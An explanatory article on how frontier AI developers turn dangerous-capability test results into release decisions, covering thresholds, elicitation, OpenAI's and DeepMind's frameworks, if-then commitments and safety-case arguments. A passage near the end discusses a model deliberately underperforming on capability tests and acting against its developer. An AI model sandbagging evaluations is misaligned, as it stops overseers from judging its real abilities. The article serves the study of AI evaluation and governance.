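# How dangerous-capability evaluation results become inputs to AI deployment decisions

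## From a test score to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before releasing a model and often during training. They usually publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy on which abilities they look for, what protections those abilities require, and how they make decisions. These policies most often cover the dangers of hacking, the automation of AI research, and help with biological weapons, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests models.

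Companies say that the results "inform" whether and how they release a model, which leaves open how much the results count. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which set out much of the approach, describes how results feed into risk assessments that "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, deployment and security. A binding result settles the decision, but if a result only informs it, the people deciding weigh it with other considerations and can set it aside. Either way, people make many choices between the first idea for a test and the model's release.

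### One hacking test, step by step

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of its Codex models, which specialise in writing software, are a convenient example because the company reached different conclusions about successive models within a few months. An invented case in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows other choices the company could have made. In it, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of a system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure.

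The process starts with a harm scenario, which describes who attacks what and how the model helps them. At OpenAI, staff write a threat model for each category of danger, and an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, approves it. The scenario determines which skills are worth measuring. Gekker and colleagues limit theirs to one jurisdiction, the next year, and insiders, meaning developers who already work at the utilities they might attack. Skill at researching a target from outside is then not worth measuring, since an insider already knows the target. It probably would be in a scenario about criminal gangs.

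The capability threshold comes next. It is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI sets its own thresholds. TechInformed reported that a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity if it could develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unreported flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. In a scenario by Gekker and colleagues, the threshold is reached when the system writes code that spreads through a network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. They could have chosen 1% or 50% instead, or compared the model with the tools attackers already have. Someone other than the company could also set the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute included "Who should set thresholds and why?" in its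 list of questions for a conference on safety frameworks.

Testers cannot check a threshold like this by attacking a real power station, so they pick a proxy task, a safer and measurable substitute for the harmful one. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges (a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text), a benchmark named CVE-Bench and a "Cyber Range". It also included tests by an outside firm, Irregular. Every proxy has drawbacks. If testers use a known software flaw and leave the internet on, the model may look up the answer; if they switch the internet off, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because the attacker would have a connection. Gekker and colleagues point out that some public hacking competitions include general computer-science puzzles that have little to do with security. OpenAI could also have run an uplift study, which compares how well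 people do a task with and without a model's help.

The testers then decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2-Codex's record result on capture-the-flag tests to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently on one task after it has filled its working memory. A harness that stopped the model at that point would presumably have produced a lower score.

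The scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Evaluators also choose the scoring rule. Under pass-or-fail marking, a model that carries out nine-tenths of an attack but fails at the last step gets zero. That may be right for assessing the risk from a model acting alone, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a human attacker who could finish the job. For that case, Gekker and colleagues recommend giving credit for each sub-task.

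The developer's own staff usually interpret the score, sometimes with outside experts. They have to judge, for example, whether a model that solves 76% of a set of puzzles would also succeed against a well-defended company. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Grey and Segerie (2025) stress in their literature review, *Safety by Measurement*, that a test can confirm an ability but can never prove that it is absent, because a better prompt or tool might have brought it out. Yet a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to rule the ability out, which means concluding from the evidence that the model is below the threshold.

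The capability determination is the developer's formal finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold. OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, even with a score of 76%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reported the same finding for its successor. The company's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) then announced its first launch "treated" as High in cybersecurity. "Treated" could mean that OpenAI applied the classification as a precaution, without a firm finding, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote more directly that the model "hits" High.

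After a High determination, OpenAI's own rules require it to reduce the associated risks sufficiently before deployment, but do not specify how. Fortune (2026) reported that the company chose safety training, automated monitoring, "trusted access" for the more advanced abilities, and enforcement against abusers. Such safeguards limit harm from a capable model without making it less capable. Shevlane and colleagues list other settings a developer could change: how many people use the model, which tools it may call, how long it may act unsupervised, whether customers may train it further, and whether to offer a smaller version.

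The last step is the release decision, in which the developer chooses among full release, restricted release, internal use and withholding. In a full release, anyone who signs up can use the model or, in the most open form, download it and run it outside the developer's control. A restricted release limits the users or the functions. GPT-5.3-Codex went first to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with access for outside software to follow (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex as faster coding agent*). Anthropic restricted access much further in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work. Internal use is still a deployment, and Shevlane and colleagues thought it might need its own testing, since a model that helps engineers write code could introduce flaws into it. Strictly, withholding means that nobody gets the model for ordinary work,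 though people often use the word for a model that is merely closed to the public.

### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from an international standard. A capability result helps show what could happen if someone willing to misuse the model had access to it and nothing stopped them, but it gives neither the probability nor the severity of harm.

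The same test score can correspond to different levels of risk, depending on who can use the model and how closely they are monitored. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model completes a certain attack in 10% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds one half at the seventh attempt. If a company opens the model to a million anonymous accounts and one user in 100,000 wants to carry out the attack, ten people each have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. If it instead opens the model to fifty vetted security firms and logs every session, there may be no would-be attacker among the users, or monitors may stop one at the second attempt.

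Gekker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk that tests might measure. Absolute risk is the direct risk from the system. Marginal risk is what the system adds to what attackers can already do with search engines, published tools and rival models. Residual risk is what remains when safeguards are in place and working. Each needs different tests, and a developer that measures one and reports it as another will mislead itself or its readers.

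CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes between whether a model is capable and whether it is useful to someone. It cites a January 2024 RAND study in which teams planned biological attacks. Differences in the participants' expertise affected the plans more than access to a language model did. That finding does not carry over to today's models, which are far stronger, but the method does because it takes into account the people using the model as well as the model itself.

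Companies base their thresholds on capability mostly because it is easier to measure than risk. Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds because experts should be able to agree, when the results come in, whether a model has passed one. Nobody can count would-be attackers as confidently. Shevlane and colleagues also had a precautionary reason. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. That assumption is sensible for deciding how worried to be, but it gives no estimate of how likely the harm is.

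### From GPT-2 to the safety frameworks

Developers were making release decisions based on danger before they had thresholds or standard tests. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is often associated with the decision.

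OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 345 million parameters in May and gave larger ones to selected research partners. A 774-million version was out by August, and the full model followed in November. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made OpenAI "more inclined" to release it. Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway, noting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that determined actors could build such models themselves. OpenAI was judging marginal risk case by case. It had named the factors it was weighing, but had not specified a credibility score or misuse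 finding that would have stopped the release.

Opinion was divided when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the caution, while others called it a publicity stunt, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. The engineer Chip Huyen thought staging did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent. The industry mostly chose instead to test models, add safeguards, and then release them.

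"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) set out a theory of that practice. Its 21 authors came from universities, research centres, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and included Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release. The paper paired tests of dangerous capabilities with "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It proposed that developers test weaker models before a large training run, test again during the run, and widen access only as evidence of safety built up. Outside researchers and auditors would also run tests. The paper acknowledged that tests can miss abilities. Users had worked with GPT-3 for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so a test before release could easily have missed that ability.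 The paper also warned that too much trust in tests could lead companies to release risky models.

METR proposed written company policies in the same year, and the first one appeared that September. Governments then took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining when a risk would be intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK government announced that countries at the summit had also agreed to develop shared thresholds, but the companies' pledge left each company to define its own, with advice from others.

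Four more companies joined later. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve frameworks had been published by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds, but several signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. The voluntary pledge has since partly become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though they still set the thresholds in it.

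*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of the companies' published safety frameworks and found the commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median score. Newer versions are more detailed, but some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

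### Four views of what a result does

People who study or run these tests disagree about how a result ought to bear on a release, and about how it does.

- Some hold that results should trigger decisions fixed in advance, so that a company chooses its response before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect.
- Others see a result as evidence in an argument about safety, which people must judge along with everything else they know about users, access and safeguards.
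- A view from the sociology of science holds that a result settles nothing until the relevant people agree that the test was a proper test of the ability in question.
- Critics of the companies' position argue that whoever controls the testing shapes what counts as a dangerous capability in the first place.

How much test design affects results matters to all of them, and most to the advocates of triggers, because a trigger is only as stable as the score that sets it off. Whether results have decided releases has to be checked against the record of particular models. A promise made in advance is worth less if a company changes its published rules when a model comes close to a threshold. If nobody outside the company can check the results, even a firm rule depends on the company's own account of what it found.

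## The view that results should trigger decisions fixed in advance

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, set out this view in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay release or further development if they are not ready. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help from it.

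### The case for deciding early

The main argument for fixing decisions in advance is that a company can judge more impartially before it has the results. At that point, nobody knows which model will reach the threshold or what a delay would cost. By the time a high score arrives, the company has paid for the training, planned a launch and watched its rivals. Staff can then argue that the test was unrealistic, that real attackers would fail at some step the test left out, or that a competitor's model is nearly as good. Any of these arguments may be sound, but the company is badly placed to judge them, because rejecting them would lose it revenue. Agreeing on the consequence beforehand makes it harder for the company to talk itself out of acting on the result.

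Under the risk management methods established in other industries, Ziosi and colleagues write, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning and later compares its findings with them. They found that safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with these methods and may even undermine them.

METR made a more political case in 2023, when it proposed responsible scaling policies. It argued that people who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what a developer should do if they arrive. People who think the abilities are decades away give up little by signing such a commitment, because they don't expect it to take effect before then. The commitment would still apply next year if the abilities arrived as soon as others expect.

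Deciding in advance which capabilities will require which protections also lets a developer start early on safeguards and security, which can take months to build. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats thresholds as a standard part of a safety framework. The companies that would be bound by this approach therefore support it, though they also write the conditions.

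### OpenAI's rules, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how much a company has to specify to turn this idea into a procedure. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that was not possible with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

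Each category has two capability thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to such harm. The definitions below condense OpenAI's.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
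| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

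OpenAI requires stronger security for every model rated High. If the rating is in biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

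OpenAI first runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model before deployment. For each evaluation, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. It aims to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available harness, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Automation suits a company that releases models often. The Decoder noted that the new version of the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, credited automation with helping it strike "a good balance".

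Slower reviews, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", check whether the automated tests point to the right conclusion. They may involve outside evaluators, specialists who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, or laboratory studies.

The automated results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. A score above an indicative threshold does not determine the finding by itself, because the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's framework does not include the indicative scores.

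When the group finds that a model is High, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose tighter conditions. OpenAI gives many examples of evidence that might meet that standard, including bounties for people who break the model's refusals, but says they are not a definitive checklist. OpenAI has therefore fixed fairly little in advance. After a High finding, OpenAI must make a case for its safeguards before release, but people inside the company judge both the finding and the case.

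Under Version 2, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. There are good reasons to put an accountable executive in charge, and OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and let employees request a summary, which should make an override harder to hide. But Version 2 leaves the decision with the people under the most commercial pressure, and the argument for if-then commitments began with the worry that people under such pressure will talk themselves into a release.

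### When a rival releases first

One clause lets OpenAI change the requirements that a result triggers. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

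The reasoning is that OpenAI would prevent little additional harm by holding back, and would lose customers to a less careful company. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful capable rival. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 for strength and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 6. OpenAI could lower its own to 7. If a third company then released one with safeguards rated 3, the minimum would fall again. The only limit on this is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

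Whenever OpenAI's advisory group assesses safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this publicly.

### The unfinished replacement for version 2

OpenAI has announced a new version of the framework but does not appear to have published one by 1 December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time and linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold.

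OpenAI has since described parts of a newer procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI still uses the old labels, and rated another model "Critical" that month, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers, but OpenAI presents it as applying its existing approach to particular legal duties.

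These additions move the trigger earlier. Under version 2, most High requirements apply at deployment, but the newer reviews can stop a model during training.

### Google DeepMind's safety margin

Google DeepMind also builds its Frontier Safety Framework around thresholds stated in words, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The third version, from September 2025, defines these as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind's "early warning evaluations" use a lower alert threshold, set to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

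The margin protects against progress between tests. Suppose that a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level, that scores rise by 4 points a month and that DeepMind tests every three months. A model scoring 79 would pass one round of tests and could be above the critical level for most of the time until the next. To prevent that, the alert has to trigger at 68. The margin can also allow for tests that don't bring out a model's full ability. If users might find prompts or tools that add another 6 points, the alert should trigger at 62. An early alert also gives engineers time to build safeguards before the model reaches the critical level.

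Any such calculation depends on fairly steady progress, but a new training method could carry a model across the whole margin at once. A wide margin also produces false alarms, which staff may learn to take less seriously. When an alert occurs, DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, analyses the risk and prepares a plan, but the alert does not settle whether to deploy. Once a model reaches the critical level, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

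OpenAI has a weaker form of the same protection. A model that reaches its indicative thresholds may already have crossed the capability threshold, but the company also promises to begin work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross it, even without a formal finding. OpenAI sets no separate score for when that promise applies.

### Which score counts as crossing

The main objection to all these schemes is that developers state thresholds in words while tests return numbers. OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether help to a novice is "meaningful". In cybersecurity, someone has to decide which targets are "reasonably hardened" and how many systems count as "many". If staff settle these questions after seeing the score, they can rationalise as freely as they could without a commitment.

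OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to a numerical one, since it refers to progress made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the faster pace must last for several months. A company that waited for this evidence would confirm that a model had crossed the threshold long after it happened, which is presumably why OpenAI offers a superhuman research agent as an earlier sign. OpenAI has not said which score would show that an agent is superhuman.

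*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds, which regulators use in aviation and nuclear power, directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. But risk is much harder to estimate than capability, so the paper gives them the supporting role.

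Suppose a society will tolerate at most one extra successful attack per century because of a model, or 0.01 a year. If *k* people a year attempt an attack with the model's help, and it raises each one's chance of success by *d*, the expected number of extra attacks a year is *k* × *d*. With 20 attempts a year, *d* can be at most 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. With 200 attempts, it can be at most 0.005 percentage points. The limit therefore depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows, and no ordinary uplift study could detect either increase. Still, to do the calculation, a company must state how much harm it would accept and how many attackers it expects, and others can then dispute both figures.

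*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the research consultancy Nemesys Insights, is the most concrete attempt to close the gap. It turns phrases from several companies' policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into numerical tests. Gupta and colleagues wanted developers to set the criteria before collecting data "to prevent post-hoc rationalization".

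The study had 527 participants with little or no relevant training. One group planned an attack on paper using only public tools such as internet search, while another had a model's help from the start. Comparing these two groups showed whether the model helped people write a better plan from scratch. A third group planned without the model and then revised with it, which showed whether it improved existing plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so the scores are expert opinions about feasibility.

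The central criterion was "material uplift". On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount, and each improvement had to be at least 10% of the measure's range. Other criteria concerned how expert the model's instructions were, how often it gave them, and how likely the plans were to succeed compared with attempts in the real world. A model counted as providing uplift in a domain only if it met all the criteria.

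Only the radiological domain crossed its numerical threshold. Amazon then trained the model against giving the help in question before wider deployment, and also updated its content filter. In repeat tests, the model scored below the thresholds. This is roughly how supporters of if-then commitments intend them to work.

The choice of rule also strongly affects whether these results set off the trigger. In every domain, experts rated at least 19% of the sampled material as expert-level or better, against a cut-off of 10%. If expert-level instruction had been enough on its own, all four domains would have set off the trigger. Gupta and colleagues chose the 10% cut-off, and the 70% cut-off for how often the model gave instructions, in discussion with specialists, and other specialists might have chosen differently.

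The size requirement is also open to dispute. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a tenth of the range is ten percentage points, so a model that raised the rated chance of success from 5% to 14% would nearly triple it and still fall short. The statistical test also makes real effects easier to miss, because it corrects for making many comparisons at once. With 20 comparisons, for instance, each result would have to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of the 5% level. Scientists use such corrections to avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but in a safety test, missing a real effect may be the more harmful mistake.

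In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI describes re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards as a "flawed approach" and proposes assessing each safeguard directly. A model that refuses ordinary participants might still help someone who knows how to get round its refusals. A retest below the threshold is some evidence that the safeguards work, but it does not show that the underlying ability has gone.

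### The proponents' reply

Supporters of if-then commitments can accept nearly all of this. Karnofsky expected early commitments to be rough and to improve with practice. Any cut-off is partly arbitrary. So is the significance level in a drug trial, but fixing it beforehand stops researchers from moving it to suit the result. If each model is judged on its merits instead, someone still has to decide what its score means, and under more pressure.

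This reply defends rules like those of Gupta and colleagues well, because anyone can read and criticise the numbers in them. Someone who thinks ten percentage points is too lenient can argue for five before the next study. The reply is weaker for version 2 of OpenAI's framework, because the published text omits the indicative scores and the advisory group need not follow them. Advance commitment there limits what the company may do after a High finding, but has little effect on whether a model receives one. DeepMind's margin helps with late or incomplete testing, but someone must still decide which score matches the critical level.

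A commitment by one company is also vulnerable to pressure from competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed industry-wide standards under which developers would show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If every leading developer followed the same rule, a clause about careless rivals would matter less. OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced.

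The proposal also requires a numerical measure, and OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th piece of a text that is *N* pieces long, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little computation and does not depend on anyone's judgment of what counts as a "meaningful" contribution to an attack.

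Perplexity is a poor guide to any particular danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI published, which come from its internal code. Longer reasoning or better tools could make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity. The other evaluations would have to catch that, and each would need its own cut-off.

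## The view that results are evidence in an argument people must judge

Some researchers would rather have developers defend such judgements in writing than try to remove them from the decision. They borrow the safety case from safety-critical industries, where engineers have long relied on it, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A capability score supports one step of that argument, and the developer has to find other support for the rest.

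*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could write a safety case for an advanced AI system. The developer states exactly what it wants to deploy and where, including the software around the model and the people who review flagged outputs. It replaces the vague aim of avoiding catastrophe with specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's parameters leaving the company's servers. It also defends its assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who train the model further will obey the terms of service. It then examines how each part of the system could cause harm, alone or in combination with others. The developer aims to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below an acceptable limit (the paper's example is 0.1%). It needs a new assessment to extend that period.

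The demand for an argument can cover training as well as release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop.

### The inability argument

The simplest safety argument is that the model cannot do the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and build it from six premises, which run roughly as follows:

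1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. A model that cannot do the chosen proxy tasks cannot carry out those plans either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after training aimed at them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing the tasks throughout its deployment, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.
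6. The red team is nearly as good as real users, and as the model, at finding ways to cause the harm.

If all six are true, the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

A failed test directly supports only premise 3. Suppose a model solves none of 40 network-intrusion tasks after its developer has trained it on similar ones. Security specialists still have to argue that nobody could complete the attack without the skills in those tasks, for example by buying stolen passwords. The testers have to argue that the training worked. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, as the best available method. If the model still fails afterwards, that is strong evidence that it cannot succeed, but only with strategies that the examples cover.

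Clymer and colleagues expect the last premise to be hard to justify, because no red team will think of everything. For example, users may build better harnesses than the testers did. A developer could argue that such improvements will be small, or promise to watch for them and reassess the model when they appear.

Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers could attach probabilities to the claims. If someone is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To be 99.9% sure of all six, they would need to be about 99.98% sure of each. If any premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily follow.

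### What it means to fail a test

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most direct attack on inability arguments. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds. Grey and Segerie later made the same point about failed tests. Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or testers failed to elicit it. In one case they cite, a new harness raised a model's score on a set of software attacks from 5% to 71%.

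In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an August 2024 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti wrote that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is "probably safe", but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He explained this with a series of increasingly hard biology tests.

Models already scored among the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad, but critics could reply that they were repeating facts anyone could look up. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) therefore had experts write questions that a search engine could not answer. The best models did about as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could use the internet. This was still a test of knowledge, and laboratory work also involves adapting a procedure until it works. When the start-up FutureHouse asked models to diagnose failed laboratory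 procedures, they did much worse than a researcher with a doctorate.

Righetti thought a company could reasonably be reassured by that last result, since a model that cannot fix a failed procedure is unlikely to be much help to a terrorist. But a pass would not have shown that the model would be much help, because a novice might not know what to ask or might lack the manual skill to act on a correct answer.

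Barnett and Thiergart agree with part of this. They consider a passed test conclusive evidence that the model can do the tested task, but doubt how far that ability carries over to other settings, so they too would not treat every pass as proof of danger. They disagree with Righetti about what a failed test shows. His claim holds only if the test is easier than the real harm, so that any model capable of the harm would pass, and if the testers bring out at least as much ability as an attacker could. He acknowledged the second condition in a note on the FutureHouse study, in which the human experts could use tools and the models could not. He wrote that the models might have done much better with web search or extra training.

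Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the two conditions. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous, *s* the chance that a dangerous model passes, and *f* the chance that a harmless one passes. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]. The figures below are invented and assume *p* = 20%.

| Test | Dangerous model passes (*s*) | Harmless model passes (*f*) | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
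|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, thorough elicitation | 98% | 60% | 29% | 1% |
| Easy test, weak elicitation | 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| Realistic trial, thorough elicitation | 80% | 2% | 91% | 5% |

The first row shows Righetti's asymmetry, in which a failure nearly removes the worry while a pass adds little to it. With weak elicitation, a failure barely reduces the worry. Barnett and Thiergart in effect object that a tester cannot know whether the first or the second row applies.

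They make a partial exception for misuse. A company worried about criminals only needs to find everything criminals could get a model to do, not everything the model could do. The company has an advantage over them because it can test a version without safety training and train that version to do harm, while outsiders get only monitored access. The exception no longer holds if someone steals the model or the company publishes it, because attackers then have the same means as the testers. It is also weaker against states, whose skill the testers may not be able to match or even estimate.

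Barnett and Thiergart see no such exception for the risk that the model itself will act against its developer. The testers would have to bring out everything the model can do, and the model might deliberately underperform. Training it on the task can counter this where people can supply correct examples, but they can't supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

Righetti was more worried about passes. He expected that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026, and that decision-makers would still find the evidence too thin to justify expensive precautions. He proposed working backwards from a trial that would convince them. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, with $50,000 each, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. The third row of the table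 covers this kind of trial. A pass is hard to dismiss, but some dangerous models would fail because the trial is so difficult, so a failure is less reassuring than on an easy test with good elicitation.

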